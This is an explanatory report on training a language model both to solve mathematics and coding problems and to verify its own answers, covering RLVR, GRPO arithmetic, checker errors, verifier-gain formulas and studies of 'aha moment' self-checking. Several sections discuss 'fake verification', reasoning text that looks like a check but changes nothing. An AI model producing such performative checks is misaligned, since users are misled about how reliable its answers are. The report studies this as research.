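# Training one model to both solve problems and verify its own solutions

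## How a model is trained to solve problems, and what counts as checking an answer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers can train it to solve mathematics and programming problems by rewarding it for correct answers. They can also train the same model to judge answers, including its own. Judging its own answers is called self-verification. Most problems people bring to a model have no answer key, so a model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones could withhold the bad ones, or try again, without outside help.

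A word problem can illustrate the two roles, solving and verifying. It comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Half of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each, and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left?

Here is a wrong solution. Three packs hold 36 sodas. Three people drink 9 between them, two people drink 8, and the last person drinks 5. The party therefore drinks 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25 sodas, which leaves 11.

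The verdict on that solution is "incorrect" because the sum includes a 3 that doesn't correspond to anyone. The party drinks 22 sodas, which leaves 14.

A model acts as a solver when it writes the solution and as a verifier when it writes the verdict. The verdict is just the word "incorrect"; the explanation after it is a critique. The same model can write both the solution and the verdict if it is given a different prompt for each. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds to a prompt, can stay the same.

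### Training on answers that a program can check

The usual way to train a solver is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models. Older methods scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts the learned judge used in preference tuning with the checks used in RLVR, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

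In each round of training, the model receives a problem and writes several solutions, each with a reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards a final answer. The solutions differ because the sampling is random. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with a reference answer or, if the task is to write code, runs the code against a set of tests. A solution that matches the reference answer or passes the tests receives a reward of 1, and any other receives 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable, and the next round begins with the adjusted model.

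The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero in this way, as it reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each of 10,400 rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for the correctness and layout of its answers. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

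The algorithm also has to decide how hard to push each answer up or down. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which remains the standard choice in RLVR, according to *Frontier Learning* (2026). The algorithm that came before it, PPO, needs a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the other answers to the same problem as the yardstick. The push on answer *i*, called its advantage, is

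advantage = (reward of answer *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers Tina's problem four times, with 14, 11, 22 and 19. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73, because GRPO gives the larger advantage, positive or negative, to whichever kind of answer is rarer in the group.

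Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. In the solution that ends in 11, the correct multiplication at the start gets the same −0.58 as the stray 3. A sentence such as "let me check that" inside a correct answer gets +1.73, whether or not the check contributed to the answer. This affects how to interpret self-checking that appears during training.

To keep a single update from going too far, GRPO limits how much the update can gain by changing a token's probability, commonly to a change of 20% in either direction. Many versions also penalize drift from the starting model, but this penalty has become optional. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), for example, uses groups of 16 answers and the 20% limit but no penalty.

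If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. The update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, and not on the number of wrong answers by itself. Groups with no spread become more common as the model improves, because there are more problems it solves on every attempt. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dealt with this by drawing extra problems and discarding those with all answers right or all answers wrong until the batch was full. Adding this step, the last of several changes to the method, raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

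The same loop can train a verifier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, give the model a problem and one of its own answers and ask it to judge the answer. The program compares this judgment with the outcome label, which marks the answer as correct or incorrect based on the reference. GRPO calculates advantages as before, so identical rewards are still a problem. If the model accepts a particular wrong answer in every judgment it samples, all the rewards and advantages are 0. Training on that answer cannot teach the model to reject it, though training on other answers might.

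### When the answer key or the program is wrong

The checking program can make mistakes. Many papers also call this program a verifier, but this report uses "checker" to distinguish it from a model in the verifier's role. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that checkers both reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore too generous when it says that RLVR has no reward model error and allows for only one kind of failure, an incorrect answer that passes. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers to a set of competition problems and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model in the same job rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6%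 of the incorrect ones. Results also depend heavily on how the checker is configured. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of common checkers, found a gap of 41 percentage points in the share of equivalent rewrites of the reference answer that they accept.

The reference can also be wrong, as in the problem about Tina's party. The published reference solution is the one with the stray 3, and it gives 11 as the final answer. A model that worked out 14 would get no credit. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them, so this is a minor issue. They also point out that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. An outcome label counts those as correct, so a verifier trained on such labels learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, which is not quite the same as whether the reasoning is sound.

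### Measures of solving and judging

The table lists eight invented attempts at Tina's problem, with labels based on the true answer, 14. The verifier gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1 and accepts those that score at least 0.5.

| Attempt | Final answer | Mistake | Outcome label | Verifier's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | none | correct | 0.91 | accept |
| 2 | 11 | adds a stray 3 | incorrect | 0.94 | accept |
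| 3 | 22 | gives sodas drunk, not sodas left | incorrect | 0.20 | reject |
| 4 | 14 | none | correct | 0.38 | reject |
| 5 | 19 | forgets the person who drank 5 | incorrect | 0.12 | reject |
| 6 | 14 | none | correct | 0.83 | accept |
| 7 | 11 | adds a stray 3 | incorrect | 0.41 | reject |
| 8 | 27 | counts only the first three people | incorrect | 0.07 | reject |

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here two of three, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, here one of five, or 20%. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that accepts every answer has a rate of 100% on both. In the table, two of the three accepted answers are correct, compared with three of all eight answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of difference the verifier gain.

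Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Researchers estimate it by averaging over many attempts, such as the 64 per problem in DeepSeek's AIME tests. In the table, pass@1 is three in eight, or 37.5%.

Majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Here 14 gets three votes and 11 gets two, so the vote is right even though most of the attempts are wrong, because the wrong answers are spread over several values. If all five wrong attempts had answered 11, the vote would have returned 11. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for language models. With 40 sampled answers per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. For R1-Zero on AIME 2024, voting raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%.

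Best-of-N selection, which *V-STaR* (2024) calls "Best-of-k", returns the attempt that the verifier scores highest. In the table that is attempt 2, a single false positive that outscored every correct answer, so the method returns 11 and gets the problem wrong. Such an error is more likely to appear when there are more attempts. Cobbe and colleagues normally let their verifier choose among 100 solutions. When they varied the number, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then declined, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

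### Things that resemble self-verification

Self-verification means that a model judges an answer it produced. The verification is intrinsic if the model has no tools, reference answer or other outside signal. Papers on the subject often measure something similar but not identical, and their results are hard to compare unless one distinguishes between the things they measure.

Self-correction adds a repair step. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning system into a reasoner, a verifier and a refiner, and notes that one model can fill all three roles. The verifier can succeed while the refiner fails, as when the model rightly judges 11 to be incorrect but then removes the 5 from the sum instead of the stray 3 and answers 16. Conversely, a model that always discards its first answer and starts again will sometimes move from 11 to the correct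 answer, 14, without having judged anything.

Reflection is any passage in a reasoning trace that returns to earlier work. "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, the answer is 11" is reflection, even though the model recomputes nothing. Chen and colleagues call passages that look like checks but have little effect on the final answer "fake verification". Word counts cannot separate these from real checks. DeepSeek's list of reflective words includes "but" and "however", and Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Both counts measure reflection, even if the researchers call it something else.

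Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model attaches to its answer. If the model in the table wrote "37.5% sure" after each of its eight attempts, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because it is right three times in eight, but it would not help anyone choose between 14 and 11. Researchers can also read the probability that a model assigns to its own text from the network's output. This is a different quantity from stated confidence, but it can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM assigned similar probabilities to its various solutions and so could not distinguish the correct ones well.

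Majority voting picks the answer that the most samples agree on, without judging whether any of them is correct. If a model makes the same slip in all eight attempts, they will all agree on a wrong answer, while a verifier that examined any one of them might still notice the stray 3.

### Three open questions

RLVR rewards only the final answer, which leaves open whether a model also learns to check its work, as the "aha moments" that DeepSeek described would suggest. A second question is how reliable a model's judgments of its own answers are, given both their true and false positive rates. A third is whether the check becomes weaker when the solver and the verifier share their weights. Cobbe and colleagues trained two separate networks to keep the solver from overfitting, though they thought it possible in principle to combine them. A combined model takes less storage and is simpler to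 run. But if whatever made the model put the stray 3 into the sum also makes the sum look right to it, the model will keep accepting 11 however often it rereads the solution.

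## When judging an answer adds something to producing it

Asking a model to judge its own answer would gain nothing if the judgment drew on exactly the same ability as the answer. Self-verification rests on the hope that models judge better than they solve. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap, but they use the name for two quantities. The first is the difference in skill, which is how often the model judges correctly minus how often it solves correctly. The second is the benefit, which is how much accuracy rises when one keeps only the answers that the model accepts. The benefit can be zero even when the difference in skill is large.

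Sudoku is the usual example of why checking an answer should be easier than producing it. Checking a completed 4-by-4 grid means looking for a repeated digit in four rows, four columns and four boxes, while filling the grid may involve trying a digit, following its consequences and backtracking. Recalled facts aren't easier to check in this way, since someone who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can't confirm "Ouagadougou" by inspecting the word.

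### From cheap checks to good verdicts

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, generalizes the Sudoku example. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one. The gap between solving and verifying is therefore the computation that the search requires. The P versus NP question is whether that search can in general be avoided, and most computer scientists believe it can't. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking a chain of deductions is computationally easier than finding one, and that this gives a model reliable learning signals without outside supervision.

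That inference assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding it, which isn't true of every problem. If a problem has only one correct answer, a solver can verify a proposed answer by solving the problem and comparing the results. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), finding the answer is then harder than checking it if P ≠ NP, but checking can be harder when many answers are acceptable. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. The problem about Tina's sodas has one answer, but checking it means redoing much the same arithmetic.

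It also assumes that the model carries out the quick check. Freivalds' test can verify a matrix product faster than multiplying the matrices, although Lu and colleagues write that no such shortcut exists. To check whether A times B equals C, one picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes at most half the time, and repeating the test makes a miss as unlikely as one wants. But a model asked whether a product is correct may not run any such test.

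Training can teach a model to check solutions that it can't produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route through a network. A valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. The model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid ones, although the training pairs supplied the correct verdicts.

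Even a model that judges more accurately than it solves may not benefit from checking its own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But if only 20% of a model's steps are correct, a verifier that rejects every step is right 80% of the time, even though it can't tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

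### Calculating the benefit

Verifier gain measures the benefit directly. Let p be the solver's accuracy, T the verifier's true positive rate and F its false positive rate. The verifier accepts a share pT of all answers rightly and a share (1 − p)F wrongly. The accuracy of the accepted answers, called precision, is therefore

precision = pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F).

Subtracting p and simplifying gives

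gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F).

If half of 100 answers are correct, a verifier that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones passes 45 correct and 30 incorrect answers. Its precision is 45 ÷ 75 = 0.60, a gain of 0.10 over the original 0.50. If it accepts only 20% of the incorrect answers, it passes 10 of them instead of 30, so precision rises to 0.82 and the gain to about 0.32. The table adds three more cases.

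| p | T | F | Share accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The gain is positive only if T exceeds F, however accurate the verdicts are overall. Halving both rates, as in the third row, leaves the gain unchanged because precision depends on the ratio of F to T, but the solver then needs an average of 3.6 attempts to get one accepted, instead of 1.8. The gain can never exceed 1 − p, so a strong solver can improve only a little.

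The formula can overstate the benefit of resampling when it is applied to a whole set of problems. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, and a verifier accepts every answer to the first and none to the second. Over the two problems together, T is 1, F is 0 and the gain is 0.5. The user can learn from the verifier which answers to distrust, but sampling again will never solve the second problem. Resampling helps only if the verifier can separate good from bad answers to the same problem.

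### Which tasks show a gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the first systematic measurement. It defines the gap as the change in the solver's mean accuracy when its answers are filtered or reweighted by the verifier's scores. When the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is verifier gain calculated separately for each problem and then averaged, which avoids the difficulty described above.

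Song and colleagues tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. They compared several ways of asking for the judgment. In the multiple-choice method, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" relative to "Incorrect". In the chain-of-thought methods, the model reasons in writing before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the tournament method, the model compares answers in pairs.

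The table gives results for the Qwen-2 models in percentages and gains in percentage points. The verdicts use chain-of-thought reasoning for arithmetic and Sudoku, and a multiple-choice format for Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions.

| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K accuracy | Gain | 4-by-4 Sudoku accuracy | Gain | Natural Questions accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | +0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
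| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | +1.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | +2.4 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | +0.8 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | +2.5 | 8.8 | +17.0 | 41.5 | +0.3 |

On Sudoku, self-verification nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did nothing for the others, even though checking a solution takes only a few comparisons. A verifier that accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones (T = 0.9, F = 0.2) would have raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 2% to almost 9%, if its correct answers were spread evenly over the puzzles. The model's own verdicts probably carried almost no information. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked Sudoku. This is an after-the-fact guess, but it fits the arithmetic results, where checking has a smaller computational advantage but most models still gain something.

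The gain also depends on how the model is asked to judge answers. On GSM8K, keeping the answers with the highest multiple-choice scores added 7.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model but subtracted 5.6 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Chain-of-thought verdicts were steadier but added at most 4.1 points for any model. When the models scored answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model whose scores the paper plots.

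Song and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement, and report that this relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute. The trend is less steady in their GSM8K figures for Qwen-1.5, where, with a cutoff score of 8, the relative gap falls from 6.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 5.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The trend did not appear in the instruction-trained Qwen models they tested.

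No model gained as much as one point on Natural Questions. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that has not learned a fact has nothing to check its answer against. But the reported results cover only the multiple-choice method, which was the less stable one on arithmetic.

### A gap for facts after all

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between supplying facts and judging them by testing both during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, wrote ten paraphrases of each, and trained eight open models from four families on the paraphrases. After each pass through the data, they asked the model to supply the answer ("What is the cure?") and, separately, to judge a correct and an incorrect candidate.

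The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answer collapsed, while their ability to recognize it declined more slowly. When training replaced an old answer with a new one, the models began to produce the new one but accepted both as correct. They were never told that the old fact no longer held.

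Davidson and colleagues attribute the earlier null result to how often the facts appeared in the models' training data. In their account, the gap between judging and producing an answer appears for facts seen a moderate number of times and disappears for facts seen often, which would include those in Natural Questions. But the models that Song and colleagues tested answered at most 46% of those questions correctly, so the explanation works only if they had learned each fact either well or hardly at all. A difference in design may matter more. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas in self-verification a wrong candidate is one that the model gave enough probability to generate.

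In one test on basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score for 50% of games, accepted 80% of correct scores and accepted 12% of false ones. If those rates held for its own answers, about 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, a gain of 0.37 over accepting them all. But the experimenters made the false scores by randomly shifting the real ones by up to ten points, and a model may find its own wrong guesses harder to reject.

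GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest model in that series, shows why the difference between a model's skill at judging and at producing answers is a poor guide to whether judging helps. Across stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, it produced almost no correct answers, often because it declined to answer, while 39% of its verdicts were correct. Davidson and colleagues report this as a gap of 0.39, the widest of the six models they compare at the same reasoning setting. But the model accepted 49% of correct statements and 71% of false ones. Because T is below F, filtering by its verdicts would make any set of answers worse.

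### What a model can learn from its own verdicts

Where filtering does help, a developer can train the model on the answers it accepted, so that it gives them at the first attempt. This training cannot add information that the model lacks, because the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, rules out creating new information by processing the model's outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the training helps because the model is limited by computation. A model may contain a good answer that it seldom reaches, and training can make that answer easy to reach, which they call sharpening.

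Their main example of a self-rating is the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. This is easy to calculate for a given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After B, there is only one ending, so that answer has a probability of 40%. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it starts with A and misses the 40% answer.

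The simplest form of sharpening samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one the model rates highest and trains the model to produce it. Huang and colleagues count a model as sharpened if, on all but a small share ε of prompts, it gives the top-rated answers a combined probability of at least 1 − δ. This definition doesn't require those answers to be correct. Suppose a model answers Tina's problem with 11 in 50% of attempts and with 14, the correct answer, in 30%, and the self-rating is how often an answer comes up. Sharpening raises the frequency of 11 towards 100%, so accuracy falls from 30% towards zero. If the two frequencies were swapped, sharpening would raise accuracy from 50% towards 100%.

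The top-rated answer also has to appear in the samples. If its probability is one in a thousand, the method needs on the order of a thousand attempts to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities has this kind of sampling requirement. Methods that explore more actively can avoid it under extra assumptions about the model.

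In their experiments, training on the most likely of 50 answers improved Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 2% on GSM8K, relative to choosing the most likely word at each step. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint in each run. When they selected answers without training, drawing more samples sometimes made results worse. One cause was a weak model whose ratings were poorly related to correctness, and another was a preference for short answers that skipped the reasoning.

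The gains from repeating the process shrink quickly. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own accepted answers to GSM8K, and the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on self-awarded rewards similarly succeeds early and later collapses.

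An outcome label brings in information from outside the model. If the checker and answer key are correct, the label acts in the formula as a verifier with T = 1 and F = 0, so the gain is the full 1 − p on any problem the solver sometimes gets right. In Tina's problem, a label based on the true answer rewards 14 even if the model favors 11.

Song and colleagues compared training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model on verdicts from a model with training it on true labels. When it trained on its own verdicts, the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct fell from round to round, which they attribute to the model settling on wrong answers that it accepts. This chance did not fall when the model trained on true labels. It did fall with verdicts from the 72-billion-parameter model, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers.

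## Self-checking that appears during reinforcement learning

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero had begun to check its own work during training. DeepSeek built the model from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual step of first training on worked solutions. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason. The reward did not depend on whether the model checked its work, whereas some later methods reward correct verdicts directly.

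*DeepSeek-R1*, later published in *Nature*, reports that the model's answers grew steadily longer during training and that the model increasingly returned to earlier steps or tried another approach. In the paper's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," before starting again from the original equation.

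The example shows the model restarting its work but not successfully checking it. In the trace DeepSeek printed, the algebra before the interruption is correct, the lines after it begin the same derivation again, and the text ends before any answer.

DeepSeek's interpretation combines three claims: that the behavior is new, that it arrives suddenly, and that it helps the model solve problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates the behavior

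*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already reflected on its work before any reinforcement learning. The test used 500 problems from MATH and R1-Zero's prompt. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it went back to verify the problem's conditions. Nearly all the other base models tested did something similar. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so the training made an existing behavior more frequent.

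*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, looked for self-checking earlier, during pretraining. The researchers took 40 snapshots of the open OLMo-2 model family from different points in pretraining. They gave each snapshot a question and a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. The error was either one the researchers had planted or one the model had made itself. Across six sets of questions, or 240 combinations of snapshot and question set, the models corrected a planted error at least once in 231 combinations and an error of their own at least once in 154. Accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining.

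One success per combination is not much, since some of the sets held hundreds of questions. The test also used only wrong chains of reasoning, so a model that objected to everything would do well, and the results don't show whether the models would leave correct answers alone. The added "Wait," also prompted the models to look again, whereas R1-Zero seemed to have learned to decide to do that on its own.

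### What the training needs to start from

If base models differ in how much they check, they may also differ in how much they gain from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Checking a solution is easier than finding one.

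Researchers trained two base models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from about step 30, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. The researchers used another language model to label the behaviors in the answers. Qwen was already verifying results and backtracking from failed attempts before training, and it did both more often as its score rose. Llama did little of either throughout.

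The two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed Llama's behavior directly. Before the reinforcement learning, in a step they call priming, they trained it on Countdown examples in which the solver backtracks, verifies results, sets subgoals and works backwards from the target. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama reached only 30% to 35% when the priming examples had no reasoning or had meaningless filler of the same length, so longer answers alone were not enough.

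Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones. Llama apparently learned a way of working from them rather than a set of solutions. A failed attempt can still contain many sound checks, such as noticing that 8 × 35 = 280 is too high. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of checking, because every set of examples that demonstrated a behavior included backtracking.

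Gandhi and colleagues also found that in the Llama model primed with all four behaviors, verification and backtracking increased during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and working backwards declined.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this kind of selection can work. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem and four are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, as in Tina's problem with one correct answer in four. If the phrase "let me check" appears in two correct answers and three wrong ones, the advantages of those answers sum to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, ignoring differences in length, and the phrase becomes more common. If it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, it is equally common in both groups and the advantages cancel. If it appears in no answers, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The calculation depends only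 on how often the phrase appears in correct and wrong answers, so the phrase can spread even if the check after it does nothing.

### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what reinforcement learning amplifies. It tracks the word "wait" through the training histories of open models, including 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models almost never wrote the word. In 17 of these runs, the trained model still wrote it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. But accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs. One trained model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%. The starting figure is low partly because of the prompt.

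The word "wait" usually came from training data. In OLMo-3 7B, it appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.0 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 13. Developers had fine-tuned 14 other models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 of the 14 began using it.

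Reinforcement learning does not always make a model say "wait" more often, even if the model already uses the word. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, "wait" did not become more frequent. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to use the word, and it stopped doing so after GRPO training.

They also tested whether the word was related to errors. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error added, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait," "hmm," "actually" or a similar word within two sentences. During reinforcement learning, these words became a better indicator of which solutions were flawed, but the model also became more likely to write them in general.

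*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a model that generates images and revises them over several rounds. During training, the rate of successful repairs per edit rose from 11% to 38%, and the rate at which the model damaged images that were already correct fell from 20% to 10%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether an image was correct, and it did about equally well before and after the reinforcement learning. This suggests that the model got better at repairing images while its internal information about which ones were wrong hardly changed. Whether the same holds for mathematical reasoning is unknown.

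### How suddenly checking appears

By DeepSeek's own counts, the combined use of ten reflective words, including "but," "verify" and "wrong," rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. The claim that self-checking appeared suddenly is based only on the word "wait," which was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

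At about the same time, at step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to this change. The new limit may also have contributed to the spikes in "wait".

Longer answers also have room for more reflective words. Liu and colleagues found that correct answers to their MATH problems averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If answers grew by a similar factor in DeepSeek's data, and its counts of reflective words are totals rather than rates, those words did not become more common relative to the amount of text.

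Liu and colleagues add that some of the growth in length may come from GRPO itself. The original algorithm divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer. This can't be the whole explanation for R1-Zero, because the same division favors short correct answers over long ones, and its correct answers also grew longer.

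In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked the behavior in smaller models. They trained ten base models on school and competition mathematics and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify behaviors such as verification and backtracking in the models' answers. The table shows six of the ten models, with accuracy averaged over six sets of problems.

| Base model | Checking behavior during training | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
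|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | rose from almost none to about 50% of answers | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | rose three- to fourfold from a low level | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rose three- to fourfold from a low level | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | high from the start, little change | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | high from the start, little change | 45.9 | 61.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | low throughout | 5.3 | 18.6 |

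*SRPO* (2025), by a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports a different result for Qwen-2.5-32B, which did little checking early in training and gradually more afterwards. The team also found that training on mathematics led the model to re-examine its steps, while training on code alone produced short answers with little explicit reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues classified behavior, whereas the Kuaishou team counted answers that contained any word or phrase from a list that included "recheck," "wait," "but" and "another way." That count rises as answers get longer, even if nothing else changes. If "but" came up at random once per 1,000 tokens on average, it would appear in 39% of 500-token answers and 98% of 4,000-token answers. The teams also used different problems and training settings, so part of the disagreement may be real.

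Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on DeepSeek-Math-7B. Keywords stayed rare throughout training, while the behaviors that GPT-4o identified increased. When the researchers read the answers, they found the model recalculating intermediate results and testing possible solutions without using any of the keywords. Kou and colleagues got consistent results when they tested the Mistral-Small-24B model that Zeng and colleagues had trained. About half of its answers contained checking behavior, but it wrote "wait" fewer than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens.

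Keywords can also produce false positives. One answer that Liu and colleagues reproduce describes a search procedure with an instruction to increase a number "and check again," which is not reflection. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it so often produced false positives, and they counted an answer as reflective only if both the keywords and a language model identified it as such.

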